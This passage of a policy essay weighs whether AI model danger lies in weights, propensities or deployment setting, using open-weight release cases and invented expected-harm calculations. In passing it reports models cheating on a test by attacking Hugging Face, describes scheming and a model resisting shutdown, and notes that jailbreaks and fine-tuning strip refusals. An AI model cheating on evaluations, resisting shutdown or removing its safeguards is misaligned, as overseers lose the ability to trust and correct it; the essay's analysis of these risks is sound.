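Some of the defences outside the model depend on the provider, so the argument that safety was never in the weights is only partly reassuring for a developer who wants to publish them. Narayanan and Kapoor count monitoring as a notable potential advantage of closed models, partly because an analyst can review an account's past requests after an attack. When a developer publishes Model B, email scanners keep working but this kind of monitoring stops. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend comparing open and closed release separately for each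 kind of misuse.

Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its deployment, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful. The two positions are closer than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor say that aligning models isn't useless, and their exceptions are cases where O'Keefe's claim holds. Their thesis is mainly about whether anyone can judge safety by looking at a model alone, while O'Keefe's is about where it makes sense to intervene. Both can be true, just as a car needs brakes even though nobody can judge its safety without knowing about the roads and the driver. They still differ on how often the benefits of a measure inside the model outweigh its drawbacks, and the intimate-images case suggests that this happens more often than Narayanan and Kapoor's title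 implies.

### Capability and propensity

The danger a model poses also depends on how it tends to behave. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) distinguishes propensity, the tendency to attempt an act, from capability, the ability to perform it. One model might try to prevent researchers from shutting it down without knowing which commands would work, while another might know the commands but use them only when told to. The paper discusses "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with those of the people in charge, and describes models with both the propensity and the capability for it as particularly concerning.

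In 2026, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, proposed the first formal framework for measuring propensities. They start from a standard formula in the theory of testing:

*P(success) = σ(a(θ − b))*

Here θ is the ability of whoever is taking the test, *b* is the difficulty of the question, *a* sets how sharply difficulty matters, and σ is a function that converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. More ability always helps. With a propensity, too much can be as bad as too little. Consider a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. On average these are worth $10, $15 and $5, so the middle option is best. A very cautious model takes the $10 and a reckless one gambles on the $500. The new formula therefore multiplies a rising curve by a falling one:

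*P(success) = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ))*

Now θ is the model's propensity, *l* and *u* are the lower and upper limits of an "ideal band", and *A* scales the result so that success is certain in the middle of the band. Narrower bands need a larger *a* to keep the chance of success near a half at the limits. If there is no upper limit, the formula loses its falling curve and becomes the ordinary formula for ability.

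Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested twelve models on four propensities: a preference for red or blue, caution about risk, introversion, and a readiness to answer beyond what the model knows. They gave each model written instructions to show a tendency at one of seven strengths. In most cases the measured propensity followed the instruction closely, with a correlation of 0.9 or more, although one model barely responded to instructions about introversion. They then used capabilities and propensities to predict which questions a model would get right. On question sets new to the predictor, adding propensities raised its score by 0.019, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. On familiar sets it made no reliable difference. Although the improvement is small and a preference for red over blue has little to do with weapons, the results support treating propensity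 as something evaluators can measure separately from capability.

For misuse, the more important result may be how easily instructions changed the models' behaviour. If a short instruction can make a model more reckless, a person can give it a tendency it didn't have. In ordinary misuse the person also supplies the harmful purpose, and the model only has to follow instructions. The Washington research institute CSIS points out in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026) that a model can be dangerous without being misaligned, because it may obediently help a malicious user. A tendency to refuse could stop such a user, but anyone who downloads Model B can remove that tendency.

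A capability without any harmful propensity can still lead to harm, but only if somebody wants the harm, gets access to the model and manages the steps that the model can't do. A model that also has the propensity can cause harm that nobody wanted. In the July attack on Hugging Face, according to CSIS, OpenAI's models obtained information that helped them cheat on a test. No malicious user had asked them to. Making models better behaved would have prevented that attack, but it would do much less to stop a criminal who has downloaded Model B.

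### A paperclip, a knife, a computer and a vial

Farahany (2025), in *The AI Control Paradox, Open Source Models*, describes opening a law class at Duke University by holding up a paperclip and asking whether it was a weapon or an office supply. It could organise papers or puncture someone's neck. By the same logic, the students' pens were dual-use and too dangerous for the classroom. Farahany ended the class by saying that the danger was people, who can turn any tool into a weapon or a cure, and never the paperclip or the pen.

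A sealed vial of smallpox has no intentions, and in a guarded freezer it may pose very little risk from day to day. Most people would still rightly call it dangerous, because they are talking about the hazard, meaning the harm it could cause.

The obvious difference is severity. One person with a paperclip can injure a few others, while smallpox could kill millions. The vial also has little use except to make people ill, apart from research on vaccines and treatments, whereas paperclips rarely hurt anyone. A kitchen knife is somewhere in between. It needs a sharp edge to cut food, and that edge can also cut people, so a manufacturer cannot remove the hazard and still sell a useful knife.

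The other features that affect the danger belong to the setting. Two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, hold the known stocks of smallpox virus. If every household had a vial, the risk would be enormous, although each vial would be no worse than before. Defences matter too. A vaccine exists, but most people alive today have never had it. If everyone were immune, the vial would pose little danger, rather like the bombers outside McKitrick's city. Location also matters. People may cook with knives at home but not carry them into an aircraft cabin, where the other passengers can't get away.

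Narayanan and Kapoor compare making a model that nobody can misuse to making a computer that nobody can use for bad things. The comparison fits in that both are general-purpose. Billions of people own a computer, almost all of them use it for ordinary purposes, and nobody expects the manufacturer to prevent fraud. But a computer supplies little of the skill that a crime takes. The criminal has to write the malicious program or get it from someone who can. A capable model can supply some of that skill itself, as a hired programmer would.

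Comparing Model B to a vial exaggerates its danger, because a vial contains the virus, while the model gives advice to someone who still needs materials, equipment and a laboratory. CSIS describes these requirements as a ladder on which each person starts with some rungs in place and a model may add others. It defines a dangerous capability as a skill that "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". The same model might give no meaningful help to a novice without a laboratory but a good deal to a trained group that has one. How dangerous a model is therefore depends on the actor and the surroundings as well as on the model itself.

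Copying sets models apart from all four objects. Farahany points out that uranium doesn't improve when someone copies it, whereas people who download a model can improve it and release the result. Because copying requires no manufacturing, a closed model may have one holder today and thousands next week. A verdict that relies on few people having the weights therefore depends on that remaining true.

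Specificity depends on what one is judging. Model B as a whole is about as unspecific as a computer, but its skill at troubleshooting work on a dangerous pathogen is much closer to the vial. If a developer could easily remove that skill, it would make sense to judge the skill by itself. If removing it would damage the rest of the model, the choice is about the whole model, including everything useful it does.

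### One model sold as two products

Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, released on November 9, 2026, again share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). They differ only in that Mythos has more permissive safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). In terms of the risk equation, the hazard is the same, and Anthropic limits exposure to it by blocking some requests to Fable and vetting Mythos's customers.

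Screening the customers of just one of the two products makes sense only if danger depends on more than the weights, which the products share. The weights still matter, because their capabilities are the reason for having safeguards. Mowshowitz quotes results from a research exercise in Anthropic's report on the model, in which some of the teams worked on bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that the submissions made with Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without it, compared with 8.4 for those made with the less capable Opus 5.5. But no submission scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic decided that the model had not reached the company's next threshold for biological risk. Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but wanted Anthropic to say what score would have been high enough. The results describe the underlying model,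 so they apply to the capabilities that Fable's filters block as well as to those that Mythos's customers get.

Earlier versions show how much a judgment of danger can depend on safeguards. When Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9, it warned that without safeguards people could misuse the model's capabilities to cause serious damage (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Less than three months earlier, the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for a public release of a model of this class, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). After a jailbreak led to temporary US export controls, the models were back by July 1. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a new filter blocked the jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic did not have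 to make the model any less capable to return it to the market.

The company and the government were evidently judging the risk of a product in its setting, though they may have judged it incorrectly. If a filter misses 1% of attempts and the attempts are independent, someone who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Whether they get to try 100 times depends on how quickly the provider notices and closes the account.

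All of these arrangements also depend on Anthropic keeping the weights secure. If a thief copied and published them, Model A would in effect become Model B, even though its weights had not changed.

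## The argument that a latent harmful capability is enough

People who want precautions based on capability alone can accept that danger depends on the setting. Their reason for acting early is that once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody controls the setting any more. The argument is aimed at models like Model B, which could help with work on a dangerous pathogen, refuses to, and is free to download. It has five premises:

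1. The weights hold a capability that gives real uplift towards mass harm, meaning that someone who uses the model has a better chance of succeeding than they would without it.
2. Nobody can rely on safeguards once the weights are public.
3. Among very many holders, some intend mass harm.
4. Nobody can undo the release or repair the harm.
5. Punishment afterwards won't deter the people who would do it or compensate the victims.

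The conclusion is that precautions must apply to the model before release, even if nobody has misused it.

In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) defend much of this argument. They write that open weights have "no undo button", that people can get around the built-in safeguards cheaply, and that licence terms are hard to enforce. They add that the absence of catastrophic misuse so far isn't evidence of safety, because waiting for clear evidence may mean waiting until a catastrophe happens.

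The argument applies much less to Model A. Its developer still controls access, so the premises about safeguards and irreversible release are false unless the weights leak.

### An invented example

A simple formula shows how the premises work together:

*Expected added harm = holders × share who intend mass harm × rise in success chance × severity*

Suppose 10 million people hold Model B's weights and one in a million of them, or ten people, wants to cause a pandemic. If the model raises each person's chance of success from 0.01% to 0.1%, publishing the weights adds an expected 0.009 pandemics (10 × 0.09%). If each pandemic kills a million people, that is 9,000 additional expected deaths.

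All of these numbers are invented. Changing one at a time shows how much depends on each:

| What changes | From | To | Expected added deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | | 9,000 |
| Holders | 10 million | 1,000 | 0.9 |
| Share who intend mass harm | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 million | 90 |
| Chance of success with the model | 0.1% | 0.011% | 100 |
| Chance of success without the model | 0.01% | 0.09% | 1,000 |
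| Deaths per success | 1 million | 100 | 0.9 |

Because the formula multiplies four factors, errors in them multiply too. If all four are ten times too high, the true figure is 0.9 deaths, and if all four are ten times too low, it is 90 million. Nobody has measured the share of people who would start a pandemic if they could, so the formula isn't enough to decide whether to publish a particular model. But it shows that a tiny share of malicious holders and a tiny chance of success can still produce thousands of expected deaths if the number of holders and the severity are large enough.

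The 9,000 is also an average that would never occur. Even with the model, there is only about a 1% chance that any of the ten attackers will succeed, so by far the most likely outcome is that none does. Several years without a successful attack after a release would therefore be weak evidence that the release was wise.

The formula leaves out benefits. If vaccine researchers used Model B's knowledge of the pathogen to save more than 9,000 lives, publishing the model would do more good than harm. The right comparison depends on what the developer could have published instead. If Model C was available and just as good at ordinary biology, only the benefits of the hazardous knowledge count in B's favour. If the developer couldn't make Model C, all of B's benefits count.

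### Does the capability give real uplift?

Tests mostly measure knowledge, and answering hard questions about a pathogen is not the same as making one. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reports what OpenAI found in August 2025 before it released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. On a test of practical laboratory know-how and troubleshooting, the model came within 1.2 percentage points of OpenAI's best closed model, and the top models were within five points of estimated human expert performance. Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well, so much of the help was already available to download. Carrying out an attack also takes more than knowing how to troubleshoot, as the low feasibility scores in Anthropic's more recent exercise with Mythos 5.2 suggest.

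Much of this is consistent with the premise, which requires only that the model raise an attacker's chance of success, even if that chance stays low. In the invented example, an attacker who has the model still fails 999 times in 1,000. Whether the model raises the chance at all depends on what the attacker could have used instead, and the table shows that a strong alternative sharply reduces the expected harm.

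A harder problem is that tests may not show how large the rise is. Zhang quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. That month, Anthropic acknowledged that it couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. But failing to rule out such help is different from finding it, and a developer who had to prove that a model provided no uplift might never be able to publish a capable one.

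So the first premise is much easier to defend as "may give real uplift" than as "gives real uplift". With the weaker wording, the argument also needs a reason to hold a model back when its danger is uncertain. The argument's defenders can cite Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), who observe in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer can open a closed model later but can't close an open one. That is a good reason to wait when waiting will produce better evidence. It is a weaker reason to wait indefinitely, since people who would have benefited from the model can't recover the time they spent without it.

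### Can anyone make safeguards last?

A developer might try to build refusals that survive fine-tuning, or leave out the dangerous knowledge. If leaving it out works, the result is Model C, and the argument's first premise is false for it because the weights do not contain the capability. For refusals and other safeguards added after pre-training, experiments so far have mostly supported the second premise.

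Hardware requirements also offer some protection. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, says that running one of the strongest open models takes at least 217 gigabytes, and calls the hardware requirement brutal. Fine-tuning such a model takes even more. Tse and colleagues therefore expect misuse of the largest open models to come mainly from well-resourced actors.

They also explain why this protection is limited. One professional team can strip a model's safeguards and upload the result, and anyone can then download it without knowing how to remove the safeguards themselves. Others can compress the model to run on cheaper machines. An open model's refusals therefore have to withstand the most skilled person willing to remove them and share the result, not just a typical user. Weaker refusals may still prevent accidents and discourage casual misuse, but these account for little of the harm in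 the pandemic example.

### Are there really people who want this?

Almost nobody wants to kill a million strangers. Most criminals want money, and most governments would worry about retaliation or infecting their own people. The number of downloads is also higher than the number of people and organizations that have the model. Hugging Face showed 410,074 downloads of GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, in one month, but one company's servers may download the same file many times.

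The invented example already allows for this, since it assumes that only one person in a million has such an intention. But the premise may be false. If the real share is one in 100 million, 10 million holders would include 0.1 malicious people on average, with roughly a 90% chance of including none.

Malicious holders also differ widely in skill, so estimating the risk requires knowing who they are as well as how many there are. Zhang proposes describing attackers by six attributes: technical sophistication, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Suppose nine of the ten malicious holders are people acting alone, each of whose chance of success rises by 0.01 percentage points, and the tenth is a trained group whose chance rises from 1% to 2%. The nine add 0.0009 expected events in total, while the group adds 0.01, about eleven times as many.

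Plenty of evidence shows that some AI users intend lesser harms. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for violating the cyber rules in its usage policy between March 2025 and March 2026. Those people used a closed model whose provider was monitoring its use. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August 2026, researchers at the security company Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

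The clearest evidence of wider misuse comes from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which on November 24 described "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were using agentic frameworks, software that lets a model carry out the steps of a break-in by itself. Security teams had built these tools to test their own defences. The agency said the attacks cost little largely because the frameworks were widely available and easy to combine with cheap open models or illegally resold access to hosted ones. One framework, Artex, was reportedly behind a breach at the European Commission, and the FBI warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it.

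The NCSC also said that none of the weaknesses were new and that the tools gave attackers no capability a typical attacker did not already have. The frameworks made attacks faster, cheaper and more thorough. The attacks were noisy and therefore easy to detect, and standard security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. This fits the NCSC's earlier forecast that the period to 2027 would bring more attacks using existing techniques rather than new kinds of attack.

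The security company VulnCheck reported less alarming figures, with exploitation steady while the number of recorded software flaws grew fast. In its *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), attackers exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, against 194 and 196 in the previous two years. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) counted 495 flaws that attackers were first known to have exploited in the first half of 2026. These were 1.4% of the flaws recorded in that period, down from 1.9% a year earlier, partly because so many more flaws were recorded. The report also counted 1,061 flaws that people had found with AI tools, of which attackers had exploited 14.

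The 1.4% figure is not a good reason to dismiss the NCSC's warning. It covers January to June, and the NCSC saw the rise from September. VulnCheck also counts flaws rather than attacks, so a flaw that attackers use ten thousand times counts the same as one they use once. An agent that finds a forgotten password or an unprotected interface may not use a recorded flaw. Attacks could therefore rise steeply without changing VulnCheck's figure much.

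Timing also explains some of the apparent disagreement within the NCSC's statements. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that in September there was not yet a visible rise in attacks comparable to the flood of software patches. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that on November 3 the agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, was still describing an unprecedented rise as something to expect in the coming months. The warning of a marked rise came three weeks later.

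The autumn record is strong evidence that some people will quickly use a widely available capability to do harm. It shows almost nothing about how many people want mass death, because a criminal who locks a company's files needs the company to survive and pay. The record also doesn't isolate the effect of open weights, since some attackers bought illegal access to models hosted by others.

### Harm that nobody can undo

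The fourth premise claims that nobody can recall published weights and that nobody can repair the harm. The first claim is close to certain, but whether the second is true depends on the subject.

In computer security, much can be repaired. Companies patch flaws, restore files from backups and change stolen passwords, and open models can help them. Axios reported that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, to investigate the July attack on its systems, and that Z.ai, the Chinese company behind both models, said its models had found more than 2,400 security flaws. On this view, publishing a capable model also helps the people who limit the damage, and the danger from any one model shrinks as defenders catch up.

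Defenders may not catch up quickly. Zhang points out that an attacker needs one successful exploit while defenders have to guard every way in, and that defenders can't fully trust unreliable AI tools in the systems most likely to be attacked. The NCSC's David Chismon also expects AI to help attackers more in the short term. But the agency found that ordinary good practice would have stopped nearly all the autumn attacks, which suggests that much of the attackers' advantage comes from people not installing defences they already know about.

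Biology is worse in this respect. In the July statement published by Anthropic, Amodei worries that sufficiently capable models may let people quickly turn viruses into pandemic weapons with widely available materials. Defence would take years even in the best case, and Amodei gives the example of Operation Warp Speed, the US programme to develop and distribute Covid-19 vaccines. People would die before a vaccine arrived. Amodei's worry is about what models may become able to do, and he wants tests to settle it. But if he is right, giving attackers and defenders the same model at the same time favours the attackers.

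### Why not punish people afterwards?

Societies do not restrict most dangerous knowledge, but they punish those who misuse it. A chemistry graduate knows how to hurt people, and the threat of prison is one reason so few do. In the example with one malicious holder in a million, we can read that figure as counting only the people the law fails to deter. They may expect to die in the attack or may not expect to be caught.

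People who expect to misuse a published model without getting caught might be right. Tse and colleagues note that a developer who has published a model's weights can't trace a particular misuse to its source. Researchers are working on hidden marks that would identify a model's output or its modified copies, but people can remove these with some effort. Licences add little protection. Özcan and colleagues cite the alleged military use in China of a Meta model whose licence prohibited such use.

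Another option is to make the developer pay for any disaster its model causes. The developer would then have a reason to test the model before release, which would serve the same purpose as a special rule about capabilities. But this works badly for very large harms, because a company can't lose more than it has. In the invented example, there is a 0.9% chance of an additional event that kills a million people. At $1 million a death, that event would cost $1 trillion, so the expected harm is $9 billion. A developer worth $10 billion would lose everything if the event happened, but its expected loss is only $90 million, a hundredth of the expected harm. Compulsory insurance might narrow the gap if any insurer would sell it. Tse and colleagues also point out that nobody has settled who is responsible when a stranger modifies an open model and then misuses it.

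### The same argument applied to fraud

Suppose the same 10 million people have a model that writes convincing scam messages, and 10,000 of them (one in 1,000) are willing to commit fraud. The model raises their chance of success on each attempt from 10% to 15%, and each success costs the victim $2,000. If each fraudster tries once, the model adds 500 frauds and $1 million in losses. At 100 attempts each per year, it adds $100 million in losses a year.

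These are serious losses, and with larger numbers they could exceed the expected harm in the pandemic case. The argument for acting before release would still be weaker. Five hundred frauds leave hundreds of victims who can report what happened, so banks and police learn how the model is changing fraud while each loss is still small. Banks can refund the money. The threat of punishment also has some deterrent effect, because a fraudster wants to stay free to spend the proceeds. The weights can't be recalled in this case either, but that matters less when the harm is spread over many small losses and people can respond before more occur.

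By contrast, a pandemic could be the first clear sign that a model gives real help in causing one. The case for precaution is therefore strongest when the harm is severe and there is no chance to learn from smaller instances of it. Most of the autumn cyberattacks resemble the fraud case, although an attack that shut down hospitals or a power grid would be much closer to the pathogen case.

### What Amodei's position takes from the argument

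Amodei accepts a conditional form of the argument. The July statement calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good, since they cost nothing beyond the computing needed to run them and are useful to businesses, developers and researchers. Amodei worries about open-weight models that do have dangerous capabilities, because guardrails and monitoring are difficult to apply once the weights are public. But Amodei wants testing, rather than assumption, to establish whether open models pose a higher risk and whether developers can reduce it. The tests would be mandatory, with an exemption for less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities.

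In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes the mechanism more clearly, comparing AI models to aircraft, which have to pass technical tests before they carry passengers. Under his proposal, a qualified outside body would test every model above a set amount of training computation for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that posed unacceptable risks. Only a closed model's release can be reversed, so for open-weight models the government would have to rely on testing before release.

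Amodei thinks such a rule would have been premature in 2023 or 2024. Dangerous capabilities were foreseeable then, but nobody knew what form the risks would take or how to test for them, and a law might have imposed pointless work while missing the real dangers. Anthropic supported disclosure rules instead. Amodei changed his mind because of evidence of actual capability, above all Claude Mythos Preview's skill at finding and exploiting security flaws. On his argument, binding rules are justified once a dangerous capability has appeared, even if nobody has misused it.

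The position leaves open what happens when a test is inconclusive. Under the June proposal, the government blocks a model after someone has determined that the risk is unacceptable, so doubt would seem to favour release. Özcan and colleagues would open a model only when there is credible evidence that people can effectively mitigate its risks. If Krueger is right that tests can't show that a model is safe, this difference could determine whether many models are released. The case for Özcan and colleagues' rule is stronger when the possible harm is more severe and irreversible, but applying it to every capable model would stop many harmless releases.

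Critics accused Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, of wanting to restrict open ones for commercial reasons. The next proposal is harder to dismiss on those grounds, because one of the organisations behind it publishes some of the most capable open-weight models.

### A framework from an open-weight developer

Concordia AI, an organisation that works on AI safety and governance, wrote the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* with Z.ai. Published in November 2026, it covers only open models near the frontier. Tse and colleagues judge the risk of a release along four dimensions:

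- **Deployment environment:** where and under what oversight people run the model. After an open release this could be anywhere, with no oversight at all.
- **Threat source:** who or what could trigger the harm, from an ordinary user with a published jailbreak to a team with a developer's resources. It also includes accidents and misbehaviour by the model itself.
- **Enabling capability:** what the model can do without additional safeguards, especially any skill whose absence would stop the harm from happening.
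- **Societal resilience:** how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm, for instance through better computer security or checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

A release crosses the threshold when the first three dimensions together exceed what the fourth can absorb. Tse and colleagues call for judging the dimensions together rather than testing each one separately. The same model, with unchanged weights, could therefore be acceptable in one year and unacceptable in another. Their approach starts with capability but doesn't treat it as sufficient, so it is more moderate than the five-premise argument may sound.

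Under the framework's rule for enabling capability, evaluators can assess a closed model as its provider intends to run it, with refusals and monitoring in place, but should judge an open model by the most that a well-resourced actor could extract from it through fine-tuning. This rule applies the second premise to testing, so Model B's refusals don't count in its favor if someone can train them away.

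Tse and colleagues also want lower thresholds for open release. A capability that would be tolerable behind a provider's controls may not be tolerable once anyone can modify the model and run it anywhere. But evaluators could count the same problem twice. If they have already measured what an attacker could extract, the fact that attackers can remove safeguards is not a reason to lower the threshold again. Wider access and the lack of monitoring are still reasons to lower it.

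The assessment puts a model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the developer can publish the weights, provided that even maliciously modified versions would pose acceptable risks. In the yellow zone, the developer restricts access or releases the model in stages, perhaps starting with vetted researchers or offering it through an API while deciding whether to publish the weights. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release. A model can move into the red zone after publication, in which case only the rest of society can respond. Tse and colleagues also want developers to review the thresholds periodically, because small increases in risk can add up over successive releases.

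### The staged release of GLM-5.3

Tse and colleagues present GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release. Z.ai announced the model on August 14, 2026, but held back the weights until August 28 because the model was good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Selected security partners tested it in controlled settings before Z.ai widened access and offered an API. According to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), the licence permits fine-tuning and commercial use. It requires a security review only from organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion that want to offer the model to others as a service.

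Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, states that the model's cyber capability "developed faster than we expected". On CyberGym, a test of finding known software flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5, slightly above two closed models, Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn flaws into working attacks, it scored 54.4, compared with 24.4 for its predecessor and more than 76 for each of the closed models. Axios reports that Z.ai had trained the model on cyber tasks in controlled environments, so the capability was not entirely accidental.

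The two-week delay gave the partners a chance to find a reason not to publish and gave defenders a short head start. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out that this guardrail was temporary, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to stay registered for as long as they use the models most capable of exploiting flaws. Such a delay makes sense if defenders can fix what matters in two weeks, but it would achieve very little for a biological capability that takes years to defend against.

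Another problem with treating Z.ai's delay of GLM-5.3 as an example of caution is that GLM-5.2 was already available to download. According to the model card, both have the same base model, and every improvement in GLM-5.3 came from the training Z.ai did afterwards. A team with enough money, data and skill could have trained GLM-5.2 further in the same direction, though perhaps not as well as Z.ai did. By the framework's own standard of what a well-resourced actor could extract, some of the hacking ability that made Z.ai delay GLM-5.3 should have counted against GLM-5.2, and holding back GLM-5.3's weights did nothing about the copies of GLM-5.2.

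## The argument that use and intent should decide

Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights before anyone had misused them. People who think that use and intent should decide would not make such precautions compulsory. They would leave Models B and C alone until somebody misuses one of them or sets out to, and then act against that person. Their argument has five premises:

1. Anyone can misuse a general-purpose tool, and its maker can't prevent this.
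2. A model does no harm until a person decides to use it harmfully.
3. The same output can be harmless or harmful, depending on who asked for it and why.
4. The law already punishes harmful acts.
5. Rules on models burden every lawful user and concentrate power in a few firms.

They conclude that rules should apply to what people do with models, not to what models can do.

### A tool that nobody can misuse

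Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, set out this position early, in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), a response to a white paper that proposed safety standards for developing powerful models. Howard thinks nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model will never be used for harm, because, like a computer or a pen, it can be used for almost anything. A regulator who insists on that guarantee therefore has to keep people away from the model itself and let them use only a narrow, controlled service such as ChatGPT.

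The people who run that service still have the full model. Howard argues that if AI becomes very powerful, they will too, and everyone else who wants power will try to get the weights through theft, bribery or blackmail, or will spend about $100 million to train their own model. A rule meant to make models safe could then produce groups more powerful than any state.

In a statement about the EU's AI Act, Arthur Mensch of the French developer Mistral argued that governments ban malware and strengthen networks, but don't regulate the programming language C just because someone could write malware in it. The programmer Simon Willison (2023) reproduced the statement.

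Howard is surely right that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose tool against misuse, but a maker may still be able to prevent one particular misuse. Many colour photocopiers can't copy banknotes but work just as well for ordinary copying. A regulator could similarly ask only that a public model be bad at one very dangerous task. If developers can make Model C, people can have direct access to a general-purpose model that doesn't help with the pathogen. But if the dangerous skill depends on the same knowledge as ordinary biology, so that developers can't make Model C, Howard's choice between open access and safety remains for that subject.

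### Does harm need somebody's decision?

Howard describes models as mathematical functions that turn some numbers into other numbers. They do nothing until someone connects them to a system that can act, so Howard concludes that developing a model can't be harmful.

The July attack on Hugging Face is an awkward case for this view because nobody at OpenAI chose it. Howard could reply that running a test is a way of using a model, and that OpenAI did choose to run the test. That reply supports the claim that harm requires use, but not the claim that it requires harmful intent. A rule that covered only malicious actors would have applied to nobody in this case. A more secure test environment would have helped, and how secure it needed to be depended on what the models could do.

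The programmer antirez takes the attack as a sign that the danger lies inside leading laboratories. He expects the first serious AI incident to happen there, while employees test a new model or make a mistake because they underestimate it. He also notes that even a closed model is only a few terabytes of data, which one person with access and the wrong goals could leak. Developers publish open models after testing them, and after similarly capable models have been available through an API for some time. He therefore considers open weights the mildest of AI's risks.

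But a leak is dangerous because it gives strangers the weights, and so does publishing them. How the two compare depends on timing, because a leaked model may be the most capable in existence, while a published one usually resembles models that defenders have already studied. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* puts the gap between the best closed and open models at about six months. The gap can be smaller for particular skills, as GLM-5.3's score on finding known software flaws suggests.

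Antirez doesn't want to rely on use and intent alone either, and he makes two proposals that respond to capability. He calls for an international safety body, because he doesn't think a single company should judge whether its own model is safe enough. He also suggests that once open models are dangerous enough in biology, their developers can leave certain branches of science out of the training data. He doesn't think open models have reached that point.

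### Three things called intent

"Intent" can mean the developer's purpose, the user's purpose, or what the developer knowingly makes possible. A hypothetical company shows how much these can differ.

The company tests its new model, Model B, and finds that it can troubleshoot work on a dangerous pathogen. Nobody at the company wants it to have this ability. The company trains the model to refuse, forbids misuse in the licence and publishes the weights, knowing that a skilled team could remove the refusals within days.

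The developer's purpose is innocent, since the company wants to help biologists and attract customers. But if the developer's purpose settled the matter, hardly any release would be wrong. In the earlier example of expected harm, ten of the ten million holders wanted a pandemic. Under a rule about users' purposes, those ten would be to blame and the company would not. Yet the company knew it was making an attack easier by giving everyone a dangerous capability with no lasting safeguard, even though it hoped nobody would attempt one.

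A company is not to blame merely because it knows its product could be misused. Car makers know that some customers will drive drunk, and phone companies know that fraudsters make calls. Few people hold these companies responsible, because their products are enormously useful, each crime does limited harm, and the companies have no cheap way to prevent it. The case against the invented company therefore depends on how bad the harm could be, how likely it is, and what else the company could have released. If "what the developer knowingly makes possible" counts as a kind of intent, then judging intent requires asking what the model can do, and a rule about intent becomes partly a rule about capability.

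If the law punished only developers who knowingly released a model with dangerous skills, a company could protect itself by never testing for them. To close that gap, the law would also have to cover developers who should have known, which in practice comes close to requiring them to test.

OpenAI faced a real version of the problem with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's safety report on the model (2026) states that Astra can find previously unknown security flaws when it has the right tools and access, and that it is the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Like the invented company, OpenAI knew about a capability that it didn't want people to misuse. Unlike that company, it kept control over who could use it, limiting the most powerful of these capabilities to a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra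 debuts* (2026). Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* points out that for open-weight models, that choice rests solely on the developer's judgement, with no shared standards to guide it.

### Who asked, and why

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks a model which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise. The user might be a student of vaccines or someone trying to alter a virus to evade the immune system. The model can't distinguish between the two, a problem that Narayanan and Kapoor illustrated with phishing emails.

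This premise is right for most of biology and computer security, but it is less clear that it favours leaving models unregulated. If the user's purpose separates a harmless answer from a harmful one, somebody has to find out that purpose, or at least who is asking. A person who runs a downloaded model doesn't have to tell anybody either. Wybitul can therefore use the premise to argue for checking users' credentials, while defenders of use-based rules use it to argue against regulating models.

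### What the law can reach

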